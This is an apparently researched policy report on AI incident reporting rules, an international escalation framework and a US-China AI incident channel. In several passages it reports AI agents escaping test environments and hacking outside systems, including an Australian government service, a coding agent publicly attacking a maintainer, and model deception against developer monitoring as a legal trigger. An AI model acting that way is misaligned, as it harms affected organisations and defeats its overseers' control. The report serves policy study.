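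Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, report that there was no consensus definition of an AI "incident" as of July 2025. In their terms, a *hazard* is a condition of a system that could lead to harm, such as a safeguard that fails on certain requests. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and a *harm event* is one that did. They count near misses and harm events as *incidents*, but not hazards. A *dangerous-capability finding* is evidence, usually from a test, that a model can do something that would put the public at serious risk, even if nothing has gone wrong.

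Any of these events could trigger a warning, each at a different time. Suppose testers find that a new model can guide an amateur through making a poison. If they report it then, the authorities may have months to restrict the ingredients. The developer later discovers that rewording a request gets past the model's refusals, which other developers should check for in their own models. Police then arrest someone who obtained the instructions but hurt nobody. A report of this near miss would help police elsewhere spot similar plots. After a poisoning, a report can still help doctors and may prevent a second attack. Reporting the capability gives the earliest warning, but also produces the most reports of threats that never materialise.

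The OECD defines a serious AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead ..." death, major disruption of infrastructure or similar harm. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, objects that a company's staff could not apply this test quickly. For example, if they learn that someone will use their model to attack a water plant's computers, they may have no water or security expert on call to judge whether the attack could plausibly cause such harm.

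### Triggers and deadlines in law

The table compares the main rules. The three American states' rules apply to *frontier models*, which are models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

| Rule | What counts | Must harm have occurred? | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Yes, though a breach of rights need not injure anyone | National authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure |
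| EU Code of Practice, most capable general-purpose models | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Unclear for a breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a breach; 2 for infrastructure |
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Yes for three, no for deception by a model | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
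| New York, RAISE Act | The same four | The same | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same four | The same | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours |
| China, generative AI measures of 2023 | Illegal content | No | Government regulators | No set number of hours |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template for the three state laws. In the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a critical safety incident is any of these:

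- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

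The *weights* are the numbers that determine a model's output, so anyone who copies them can run the model. A *catastrophic risk* is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

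All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer must then tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The shorter deadline applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, so an imminent risk does not trigger a report on its own. For example, the theft of a model's weights does not qualify by itself, even if the thieves could use them to kill someone the next day.

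That gap can delay a report by weeks. Suppose thieves copy the weights on 1 March and someone uses them to injure a person on 10 April. A California developer that learns of the injury the same day has until 25 April to report, 55 days after the theft. If it never learns of the injury, it does not have to report.

New York and Illinois have shorter deadlines than California, and the reporting period can also start earlier. Under the texts from the New York State Senate (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, while California's period begins when the developer discovers the incident. All frontier developers in California must report incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be penalized, up to $1 million,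 for failing to do so.

New York first adopted a much broader rule, then narrowed it before it took effect. The version that the governor signed in December 2025 covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", a phrase already in an early State Senate bill. These events included the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of controls and unauthorised use of a model, according to the National Law Review. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* also lists a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user". An amendment replaced this list with California's four triggers, which gave developers nearly uniform rules but removed most of the New York triggers that applied before harm occurred. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on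 1 January 2027.

In the EU, the AI Act's detailed reporting deadlines apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A separate article requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a way to meet that duty. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a company that follows the Code must report a serious disruption of infrastructure even if it only reasonably suspects that its model was the cause.

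The Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches could trigger reporting before harm occurs, because a breach can be discovered before it harms anyone. But the AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention breaches, so a company could argue that a breach counts only if it has caused one of the listed harms. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* notes that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open.

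China's 2023 trigger does not require harm to have occurred, but it concerns what a model produces and is mainly meant to control information. Newer, non-binding guidelines from a national standards committee cover AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, among other incidents. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

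Reporting rules can aim to spread lessons or to hold companies responsible. Wei and Heim found that few systems in other industries try to do both, because the threat of a fine discourages people from reporting. The European Commission has tried to reduce the fear of penalties by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. California keeps reports out of its public records. Its new protections for employees who raise concerns cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

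### Eight gates for an international response

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, ask which AI incidents need an international response. Their framework is a flowchart with eight gates:

1. Did AI help cause the event? If not, the assessment ends.
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use? If so, the assessment ends.
3. Did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leave the developer's control, or did the developer lose control of the model? Any of these leads to immediate escalation, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm.
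4. Does the event share a root cause with others in a set period? If so, assessors treat them as one incident.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach Level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing the event require international coordination?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Did people narrowly avert harm in a way that reveals a weakness in other systems or countries?

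An incident escalates if it meets a condition at gate 3, or if it causes harm of Level 4 or above and crosses borders. Less severe incidents produce an "alert" if they matter across borders or reveal a wider weakness. The alert is only a request for governments to share information or offer support, so it is in effect a notification. Assessors discard everything else.

Gate 3 resembles the list of diseases that states must always report. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, Gomez and Machado (2026) justify this gate because there is little time to intervene and no single organisation can see the whole path from the event to the harm. Gate 4 comes from EU rules that make financial firms combine computer failures with the same root cause. Without it, a hundred small incidents caused by one flaw would each fall below the severity threshold.

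### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues applied the framework to ten incidents. Five escalated, two produced alerts and three ended in a discard:

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
| Users made sexual deepfakes with the chatbot Grok | Escalate | Severe when taken together |
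| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Severe when taken together |
| Russian military intelligence ran influence campaigns with AI-generated news | Escalate | Related events, across borders and hard to reverse |
| A pro-Kremlin network planted false stories in AI training data | Escalate | Related events, across borders and hard to reverse |
| A platform for AI agents left its database exposed | Alert | Little harm, but a serious near miss |
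| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Limited harm, but a sign of wider risk |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | Nobody had confirmed that AI was involved |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to select targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly did not tell police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the attack |

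The ricin case shows a weakness in the order of the framework's gates. Help with a chemical or biological weapon is grounds for immediate escalation, but the assessment ended before that gate because the role of AI was uncertain. An unconfirmed report of this kind should be verified, but the framework does not include verification as an outcome. Health officials, by contrast, must assess a potentially dangerous outbreak even if nobody knows its cause.

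The deepfake and psychological harm results are hard to reconcile with the framework's own scale. Gomez and colleagues report that both incidents passed the severity gate once assessors had grouped the separate events, but that neither reached Level 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored Level 3 in several categories, and the framework has no rule for adding these scores together. The decision to escalate therefore seems to rest on a judgement that is not in the published criteria. The espionage case raises a similar doubt, because a cyberattack is not among the paper's three conditions for immediate escalation.

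The same team designed the framework, chose the incidents and scored them, so the test cannot show whether other people would reach the same answers. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that assessors might disagree about the cases, and they propose exercises with outside participants. A better test would have officials from many countries judge the same cases independently, as in Haustein's study of the health regulations.

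Ten cases are also too few to measure reliability. Even if all ten answers were right and the cases were a random sample, the true error rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. In fact, the team picked well-known incidents to cover particular risks, so the test doesn't show how often the framework would flag the minor faults that make up most of a company's incident log. It is more useful for finding gaps in the rules.

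### Four reasons why rules miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues identify four features of existing rules that cause some events to go undetected. Their account of the statutes is broadly right, but some details differ from the legal texts.

Requiring confirmed harm is a problem because a developer may see that a model has helped someone work on a weapon, or that its weights have been stolen, without ever seeing what happens next. The people who see the harm may not know that a model was involved. California's definition for company reports counts a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury. Gomez and colleagues also include property damage, but that wording comes from the section that protects whistleblowers.

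They also name the deception clause as the only current trigger that works without confirmed harm. That is correct for California, although the clause still requires evidence of a materially greater catastrophic risk. The EU Code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches may be another such trigger. Separately, California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries, by default every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. These could reveal a danger before an incident, but a quarterly summary is too slow for an emergency.

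The rules also assess each incident separately. At its peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour, and a reviewer who looked at them one by one could miss the scale of the harm. California's law uses the phrase "a single incident" only in its definition of catastrophic risk. The EU's Act accounts for accumulated harm somewhat more than Gomez and colleagues imply, because it sets a two-day deadline for a "widespread infringement", which can include conduct that harms people's collective interests in several countries. Neither law specifies how a company should group small events that share a cause.

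A company's duty officer cannot easily apply a threshold that depends on whether an event violates "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion are much clearer, but Gomez and colleagues object that they leave out moderate harm, such as a breach that causes psychological harm among 10,000 users. The objection holds for that example but not for the whole law, because a single injury is enough when it results from a theft of weights or a loss of control.

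Under the EU's rules for financial firms, the measures of a serious computer failure include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, and costs above €100,000. Staff can check these figures during an incident. AI companies could count affected users and hours of disruption in the same way, but not the severity of psychological harm.

Finally, reporting rules are designed for events with a beginning and an end, but some harms are continuous. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule triggered by any such harm would always be in effect, so they propose reporting abnormal changes instead. If the share rose to 0.1%, for example, about 200,000 more people would be affected, and the company would have to notify the regulator.

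Some of the 500,000 people would have had the same symptoms without a chatbot, so the figure does not measure how many people a chatbot has harmed. A change in the rate is better evidence, but new users or a more sensitive detector could also cause one. To track the rate, companies would first need to share definitions and measure continuously. At present, each publishes occasional studies of categories it has defined itself.

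### Proposals for earlier reports

Under Ortega's proposal, a company releasing a frontier system would first write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument, rather than one that meets a general definition of harm. For example, if a company had claimed that its model could not help a non-expert attack the electricity grid, and then found it giving someone such help, the company would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could coordinate containment, investigate the cause and order all relevant companies to improve their safeguards.

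The idea follows American nuclear practice. In 2024 a nuclear plant operator notified its regulator that a secondary containment system had been out of action for eight hours. Nothing suggested that the reactor was in danger, but the plant's safety depended on that system. Ortega's trigger would likewise require a report when a safeguard fails, without anyone having to estimate the probability of a disaster.

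A company could reduce its duty to report by making fewer claims. Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release and require certain broad claims, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But the broader the claim, the harder it is to tell which events weaken it, and Ortega leaves the standard of evidence for later work. The proposal covers only publicly available systems, so it would miss a failure during internal testing.

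*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes that reporting begin even earlier, when a dangerous capability is discovered. Companies and independent researchers would report such findings to a government coordinator, who would pass the important ones to agencies able to prepare. For example, if testers found that an unreleased model could break into the software that runs power stations, the operators could use it to find and repair the weaknesses before criminals had a similar model. The proposal follows the usual practice in computer security, where researchers report a flaw privately so that the maker can fix it before it is made public.

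O'Brien and colleagues took their definition of a dangerous capability from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The definition covered tasks that pose "a serious risk" to security or public health. Many of the experts they interviewed thought such definitions were too vague. Companies afraid of penalties might report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while others might report nothing because they were unsure the law would protect them. A list of agreed tests and scores would be clearer, but it would need constant revision as models improve.

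Zhang and colleagues make a similar case for China, whose national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. They want regulators to require each leading developer to have a *frontier safety policy*. The developer would decide in advance which tests to run, which results count as dangerous and what safeguards each result would trigger. A framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI already has "yellow lines" that require more oversight and "red lines" that can stop a model's release. Zhang and colleagues also recommend dedicated channels for companies to inform the authorities.

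These policies would make a test result the trigger, so reporting would start much earlier than if it depended on an incident. Their main weakness is that the company usually chooses both the test and the threshold. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development from its own policy in February 2026, and that only three of 13 Chinese developers in one survey had published results from risk evaluations. For this reason, they want binding rules. A regulator would still need enough expertise to notice when a company had chosen an easy test.

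### Agents that left their test environments

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes how a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

A short public account may leave out details that determine whether any law required a report. The table assumes that an agent entered another organisation's computers and that nobody was injured.

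| Rule or proposal | Would it require a report? |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Only if the agent deceived its developer, outside a test designed to elicit this, and showed a materially greater catastrophic risk |
| New York and Illinois | Same conditions as California, but neither law was yet in force |
| New York's original version | Probably, if the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm; the amendment replaced it before it took effect |
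| EU Code of Practice | Possibly within five days, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Gomez and colleagues | Yes, if leaving the test environment counts as loss of control |
| Ortega | No, if the system was not yet in public use |

An AI agent can leave a test environment through a flaw in the environment's design without deceiving anyone. California would not require a report in that case, even if the agent then entered a hospital's network, unless the intrusion caused injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. This is a strong argument for making loss of containment itself a trigger. The trigger would need a lower limit so that companies do not have to report every harmless test in which an agent opens the wrong file. Unauthorised access to a system outside the company would be a sensible limit, because it is easy to recognise and already puts another organisation at risk.

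The public cannot tell whether either company filed a report in California, because the state keeps these reports confidential. The companies' voluntary disclosures informed other developers and regulators, but the companies decided when and how much to disclose.

The European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Since August the Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the EU's incident rules do not apply when a developer first learns what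 a new model can do. The exemption makes much less sense once an agent has entered someone else's computers than it does for an experiment that stays inside a laboratory.

### No agreed count of incidents

Nobody knows how often AI incidents occur, so regulators have no base rate for setting a threshold such as "more than ten serious near misses a month". The best-known public collection, the AI Incident Database, relies on volunteers and includes alleged harms. The OECD's monitor searches the news. If the number of incidents in either doubles in a year, the cause could be more failures, more users or more journalists writing about AI. Wei and Heim add that these databases often lack the details needed to learn from a failure.

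If researchers know roughly how many events go unreported, they can correct the total, then divide it by a measure of activity to get a rate. In aviation, one study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the American regulator's reporting systems, and the corrected total can be divided by the number of flights. For AI, there is no comparable estimate of missing reports, and no agreement on whether to divide by users, conversations or hours of work by agents.

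California must publish its first anonymised summary of incident reports from January 2027, New York from January 2028 and Illinois by January 2029. Because these states' reporting triggers mostly require death or injury, the summaries may contain very few cases and almost no near misses, so a total of zero would be weak evidence of safety.

A regulator can still set some thresholds without a base rate. It can require a report of every theft of model weights, or of any failure that affects more than 100,000 people, because staff can check these conditions one event at a time. It cannot know in advance how many reports will arrive or what share will prove unimportant. It could sensibly start with a short list of triggers that apply before harm occurs, ask for only a brief initial report so that each unnecessary notification takes little work, and revise the list after a year or two of results.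 Thresholds for an abnormal rise in incidents need to wait until companies have counted the same things in the same way for long enough to know what is normal.

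## Warning another government of an AI incident

Companies report AI incidents to a state office under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, but those laws do not require anyone to tell a foreign government. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for informing each other of such incidents. They have not published rules for using it, so it is unclear how it would work or how much it would help.

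### What the two governments agreed

On 20 September, during trade talks in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese vice premier He Lifeng that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events, as Stanciuc reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Bessent presented this as a way to communicate, not as a treaty. The talks did not cover American export controls on AI chips, an issue China has long wanted to reopen.

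President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended five days later, and each government published its own list of results. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), AI is the seventh of eight items, just before the lease of two pandas to a zoo in Atlanta. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both governments, which differ slightly:

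| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American wording does not limit the channel to systems more capable than people. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

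In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He described the channel as a direct way for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents. Such a message would usually be a notification rather than an alert.

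It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. On 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, declined to say when the first meeting would be or who would attend, and referred the question to the department responsible, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent told CNBC the next day that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

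No account of a separate AI dialogue session seems to have appeared by early December. Officials may have met privately, or the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What the agreement leaves open

Neither government has said who will staff the channel, which incidents each side must report or what it should do after receiving a message, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Staffing matters because a finance ministry negotiated the arrangement for the United States, and finance officials do not normally investigate stolen models or runaway agents.

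The American proposal of 20 September suggests "national security event" as a threshold, but officials could interpret it very differently. For example, OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes health insurance statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients. One official might see a harmless intrusion into a statistics site, while another might see an American AI system breaking into a foreign government's computers without being told to. If the computers had been Chinese, the American and Chinese governments could easily have disagreed about whether the incident called for a message.

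The agreement also leaves open whether a government must report an incident inside a private company, whether it may share the other government's messages with third countries, and whether any events will trigger a warning before harm occurs.

### The case for a channel

The argument for a dedicated channel has three premises:

1. A malfunction of an AI system can look like a deliberate attack.
2. The existing lines between Washington and Beijing are slow and lack people who understand AI.
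3. Sending a notice costs little compared with the crisis it might prevent.

All three are plausible, but each needs some qualification.

#### Can a malfunction look like an attack?

An AI agent that breaks into a foreign network may leave the same traces as a hacker working for a government. The victim can see stolen passwords and connections from American or Chinese addresses, but not the instructions the agent received. Based on the technical evidence alone, the victim could therefore mistake the incident for a state attack.

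Such a mistake is less certain to lead to a military crisis. Governments regularly discover foreign intrusions, usually take weeks or months to decide who was responsible, and respond with sanctions or indictments much more often than with force. This delay leaves plenty of time for a phone call through an embassy.

Intrusions into a few kinds of targets leave governments much less time to respond than other AI incidents do. An intrusion into missile warning computers or a power grid during a confrontation over Taiwan could force leaders to decide within hours how to respond. As with the missile alarms of 1979 and 1980, a false signal is more dangerous when leaders already fear an attack. This justifies an urgent line between governments for a small number of severe incidents, while others could go through slower technical contacts.

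#### Would anyone answer?

The two countries already have a hotline between their leaders, agreed in 1998, and one between their defence ministries, agreed in 2008. A 2015 cyber agreement provided for a third, to handle disputes over requests to investigate hacking. A leader or general who receives a call about a malfunctioning model would have to find an expert before judging it, so the second premise is probably right about technical staff.

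The obvious objection is that China has often not answered, and a new line would not change that:

| Date | Event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade | Jiang Zemin, China's president, did not speak to President Clinton for a week |
| April 2001 | A US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided | American officials could not reach their counterparts for hours |
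| October 2020 and January 2021 | American officials learned that China feared a US attack | General Mark Milley phoned General Li Zuocheng to reassure him, and Li took both calls |
| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan | China cancelled several military talks, which resumed after a summit in November 2023 |
| February 2023 | The United States shot down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister refused a call from the US defense secretary |
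| September 2024 | China tested a long-range missile over the Pacific | China gave the United States advance notice |

This record is serious evidence against relying on a conversation in a crisis. New phone lines would not resolve Chinese officials' objection that crisis lines make it safer for American forces to operate close to China. They also would not help Chinese officers, who may lack the authority to say anything before their leaders have agreed on a position.

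But the table probably makes the lines look worse than they are, because the press is more likely to report a refused call than a routine one. The unanswered calls also came when the two governments were already in a dispute and the caller wanted a discussion. By contrast, Milley's calls offered reassurance, and the 2024 missile notice needed no reply. An AI channel should therefore work even if nobody in Beijing or Washington is ready to talk. It could carry a written notice, which a duty officer would acknowledge without commenting on its contents. This would ensure delivery, but the recipient might still not believe the message.

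#### What a notice costs

A notice takes minutes to write, but sending it can harm the sender's interests. It may reveal that a developer has a more capable model than its rivals thought, or that the developer's security is poor. Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, so he is unlikely to favour messages that help Chinese developers catch up. The reporting state also suffers the embarrassment while others get much of the benefit, as with disease outbreaks.

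Officials can limit these risks by describing the danger and leaving out the method. They might write that an agent can break into a common type of industrial controller, and name the version that needs fixing, without explaining how the developer trained the agent. Reporting some incidents would still reveal a capability, however carefully officials worded the notice. Governments will probably keep quiet about those incidents unless they expect the other government to find out anyway.

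A government could also send a false notice, for example by describing its own cyberattack as a malfunction to delay the response. The recipient should therefore consider how much more likely the notice is after a real malfunction than after an attack.

Suppose Beijing finds an intrusion from American computers and thinks there is a 50% chance that it is an attack. Washington would send a notice after 90% of malfunctions, but also after 30% of attacks, as a cover story. A notice should then reduce Beijing's estimate to 25%:

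0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.9) = 0.25.

That is useful but hardly reassuring. Suppose the notice also includes information Beijing could use to stop a real attack, such as the addresses of the computers the agent is using. An attacker would rarely reveal this. If only 3% of attacks came with such a notice, Beijing's estimate of the chance of an attack would fall to about 3%. A notice is therefore most credible when it gives the recipient the means to protect itself.

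#### Can a channel add confusion?

Once a channel exists, governments can also draw conclusions from silence, so it matters whether they have agreed when to send a message. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the United States and China have not agreed which incidents call for a message or how the recipient should respond, though he points to the Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as a precedent. Without such an agreement, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

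The same example makes the risk clearer. The last column is Beijing's estimate if no notice arrives:

| What Washington does | Chance of attack after a notice | Chance of attack after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Reports 90% of malfunctions; sends a false notice after 30% of attacks | 25% | 88% |
| Reports 90% of malfunctions, with details that help the victim; does so after 3% of attacks | 3% | 91% |
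| The same, but reports only 40% of malfunctions | 7% | 62% |

A reliable channel makes a notice more reassuring and silence more alarming. This becomes dangerous when the two governments have different ideas of what Washington would report. If Beijing expects notice of 90% of malfunctions but Washington reports only 40%, Beijing will take silence to mean a 91% chance of attack, when the correct figure is 62%. Washington may also be silent because the developer has not yet noticed that its agent has escaped, and agreeing on criteria cannot prevent that kind of silence.

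Silence was already ambiguous before the channel existed, and a phone line at least lets the victim ask what happened. But the victim may not ask if it assumes from the silence that the other side is hostile. Both governments should therefore agree in writing that a missing notice is not evidence of hostile intent, and that either side may ask about an unexplained event. This would require very little of them, and they could do it before agreeing on a full list of incidents.

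### How the proposed designs differ

Several groups have proposed ways to fill the gaps, but they differ on what to settle first. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, favours a voluntary, three-tier civilian channel and a standing dialogue modelled on the talks that American and Chinese officers have held since 1998 under a maritime agreement. The officers discuss safety at sea and in the air, and can review a near collision without first settling who owns the waters. Similarly, AI officials could examine an agent's escape without first agreeing on rules for the whole technology.

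Tiers would let technical staff exchange news of a minor failure without alerting a minister, as the American missile warning system did with its three levels of conference, but the governments would have to place each incident in the same tier. A voluntary channel is easier to agree on than a compulsory one, but it leaves each government free to stay silent when the news is most damaging. A civilian channel may not reach officers who see an intrusion into a military network, so it needs a fixed connection to any line that results from the planned military memorandum. Otherwise, a government might deny an incident on one line and admit it on the other.

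*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of regular contact before a crisis begins. The Washington–Moscow hotline is a useful precedent, since its operators exchanged test messages every hour and would have noticed quickly if the line had failed. An AI channel could have a weekly test and a yearly exercise with an invented incident. The test messages should look nothing like real ones, because NORAD's use of the same format for both contributed to the false alarms of 1980.

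Regular contact between governments does not establish which incidents warrant a message, and LaRoche wants to close that gap. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, goes further and favours crisis arrangements that governments agree in advance. These could specify who has authority to speak, how quickly the other side must acknowledge a message, and which steps both sides will avoid while they investigate. Such arrangements save the most time in an emergency, but they take the longest to negotiate, and the two governments would have to discuss their likely reactions to an attack.

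Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, thinks cooperation could start smaller, with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could still hold it back, according to EconoTimes. These exchanges would also let engineers on each side learn the other's terms. Even the two governments' names for the technology differ, and a translator under pressure should not have to decide whether "loss of control" means that a model has been stolen or that it is not following instructions.

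The proposals work better as a sequence than as alternatives. The governments could begin with named duty officers, test messages and a rule about silence, none of which requires them to agree on what an AI catastrophe is. They could then add a short list of incidents that always require a notice, such as the theft of a leading model's weights or an agent's intrusion into a foreign government's network. Promises about how each government would respond are the hardest part and could come last. The main risk is that the governments stop after the first step and mistake a working communication line for a complete warning system.

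### Countries without a leading AI developer

The Australian case shows why a channel between two powers is not enough. The model belonged to an American company and the computers to the Australian government. Like Australia, most countries have no frontier AI developer but do have hospitals, banks and power stations that a runaway or stolen model could damage.

The United States and China mainly want to avoid mistaking each other's accidents for attacks, and may want to keep their developers' failures secret, whereas other countries need to know what to repair or disconnect. A hospital in Nairobi can't use a message that reassures Beijing about American intentions but doesn't identify the vulnerable software. These other countries also have little to offer in exchange for information about models, so developers' governments have less reason to share it.

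Countries that rely on others for warning of an AI incident can offer detection and enforcement in return for prompt notice. Sweden had no part in the Chernobyl accident but was the first to reveal it abroad, and a country with good computer security could similarly be the first to spot an escaped AI agent. Many countries also host data centres, and if a thief stores a stolen model in one, only the local police can lawfully seize the server.

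A worldwide arrangement would need fewer connections if a central office received and forwarded messages, as the IAEA does for nuclear accidents. Twenty governments would need 190 lines to connect every pair directly, but only 20 to connect each government to the office. Governments would have to trust the office with embarrassing news, however, and a single leak could discourage all of them from reporting such news.

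The American and Chinese governments disagree about global governance of AI. Asked on 28 September whether the new dialogue meant a change in China's position, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China was willing to keep talking with the United States, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). A treaty that restricts models is therefore unlikely for now.

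A treaty limited to notification would be a much smaller commitment. The 1986 nuclear convention requires states to warn one another but sets no rules for running reactors, and the Soviet Union and the United States both joined it during the Cold War. An AI version could likewise require the responsible state to give warning when an event has occurred or is likely and may affect another country. Kratsios's objection would apply less to such a duty than to shared rules for developing AI, although the administration might still see it as a first step towards them.

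Governments can also use their national computer emergency teams, which have exchanged technical warnings for decades. These teams could share the network addresses and software flaws involved in an AI incident without identifying the developer. Their warnings would help defenders quickly, but a foreign minister could not learn from them whether the incident was deliberate. The simplest way to improve the US-China channel would be to let either government pass on the technical part of a notice immediately and require it to warn any third country directly at risk.

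### A stolen model, hour by hour

In a hypothetical case set in March 2027, an American developer discovers that an unknown party has copied the weights of its most capable model, which can find and exploit software flaws with little human help. To avoid attention, the thief sent the one-terabyte file out at 100 megabits per second, which took about 22 hours.

Suppose also that Washington and Beijing have by then opened a basic channel, with duty officers but no agreed list of incidents. The first two days might go like this:

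| Hours since discovery | Event | Who now knows | Trigger met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Software flags the unusual traffic, six hours after the copy was complete | The company's security staff | The company's own |
| 3 | Staff confirm that the file contained the weights and trace it to a rented server in a third country | The company's leaders | Possibly the EU Code's, with five days to report |
| 5 | The company phones the FBI | US law enforcement and security officials | None that compels the call |
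| 9 | Washington sends notices to Beijing and to the country with the server | Duty officers in both | "National security event", in the officials' judgement |
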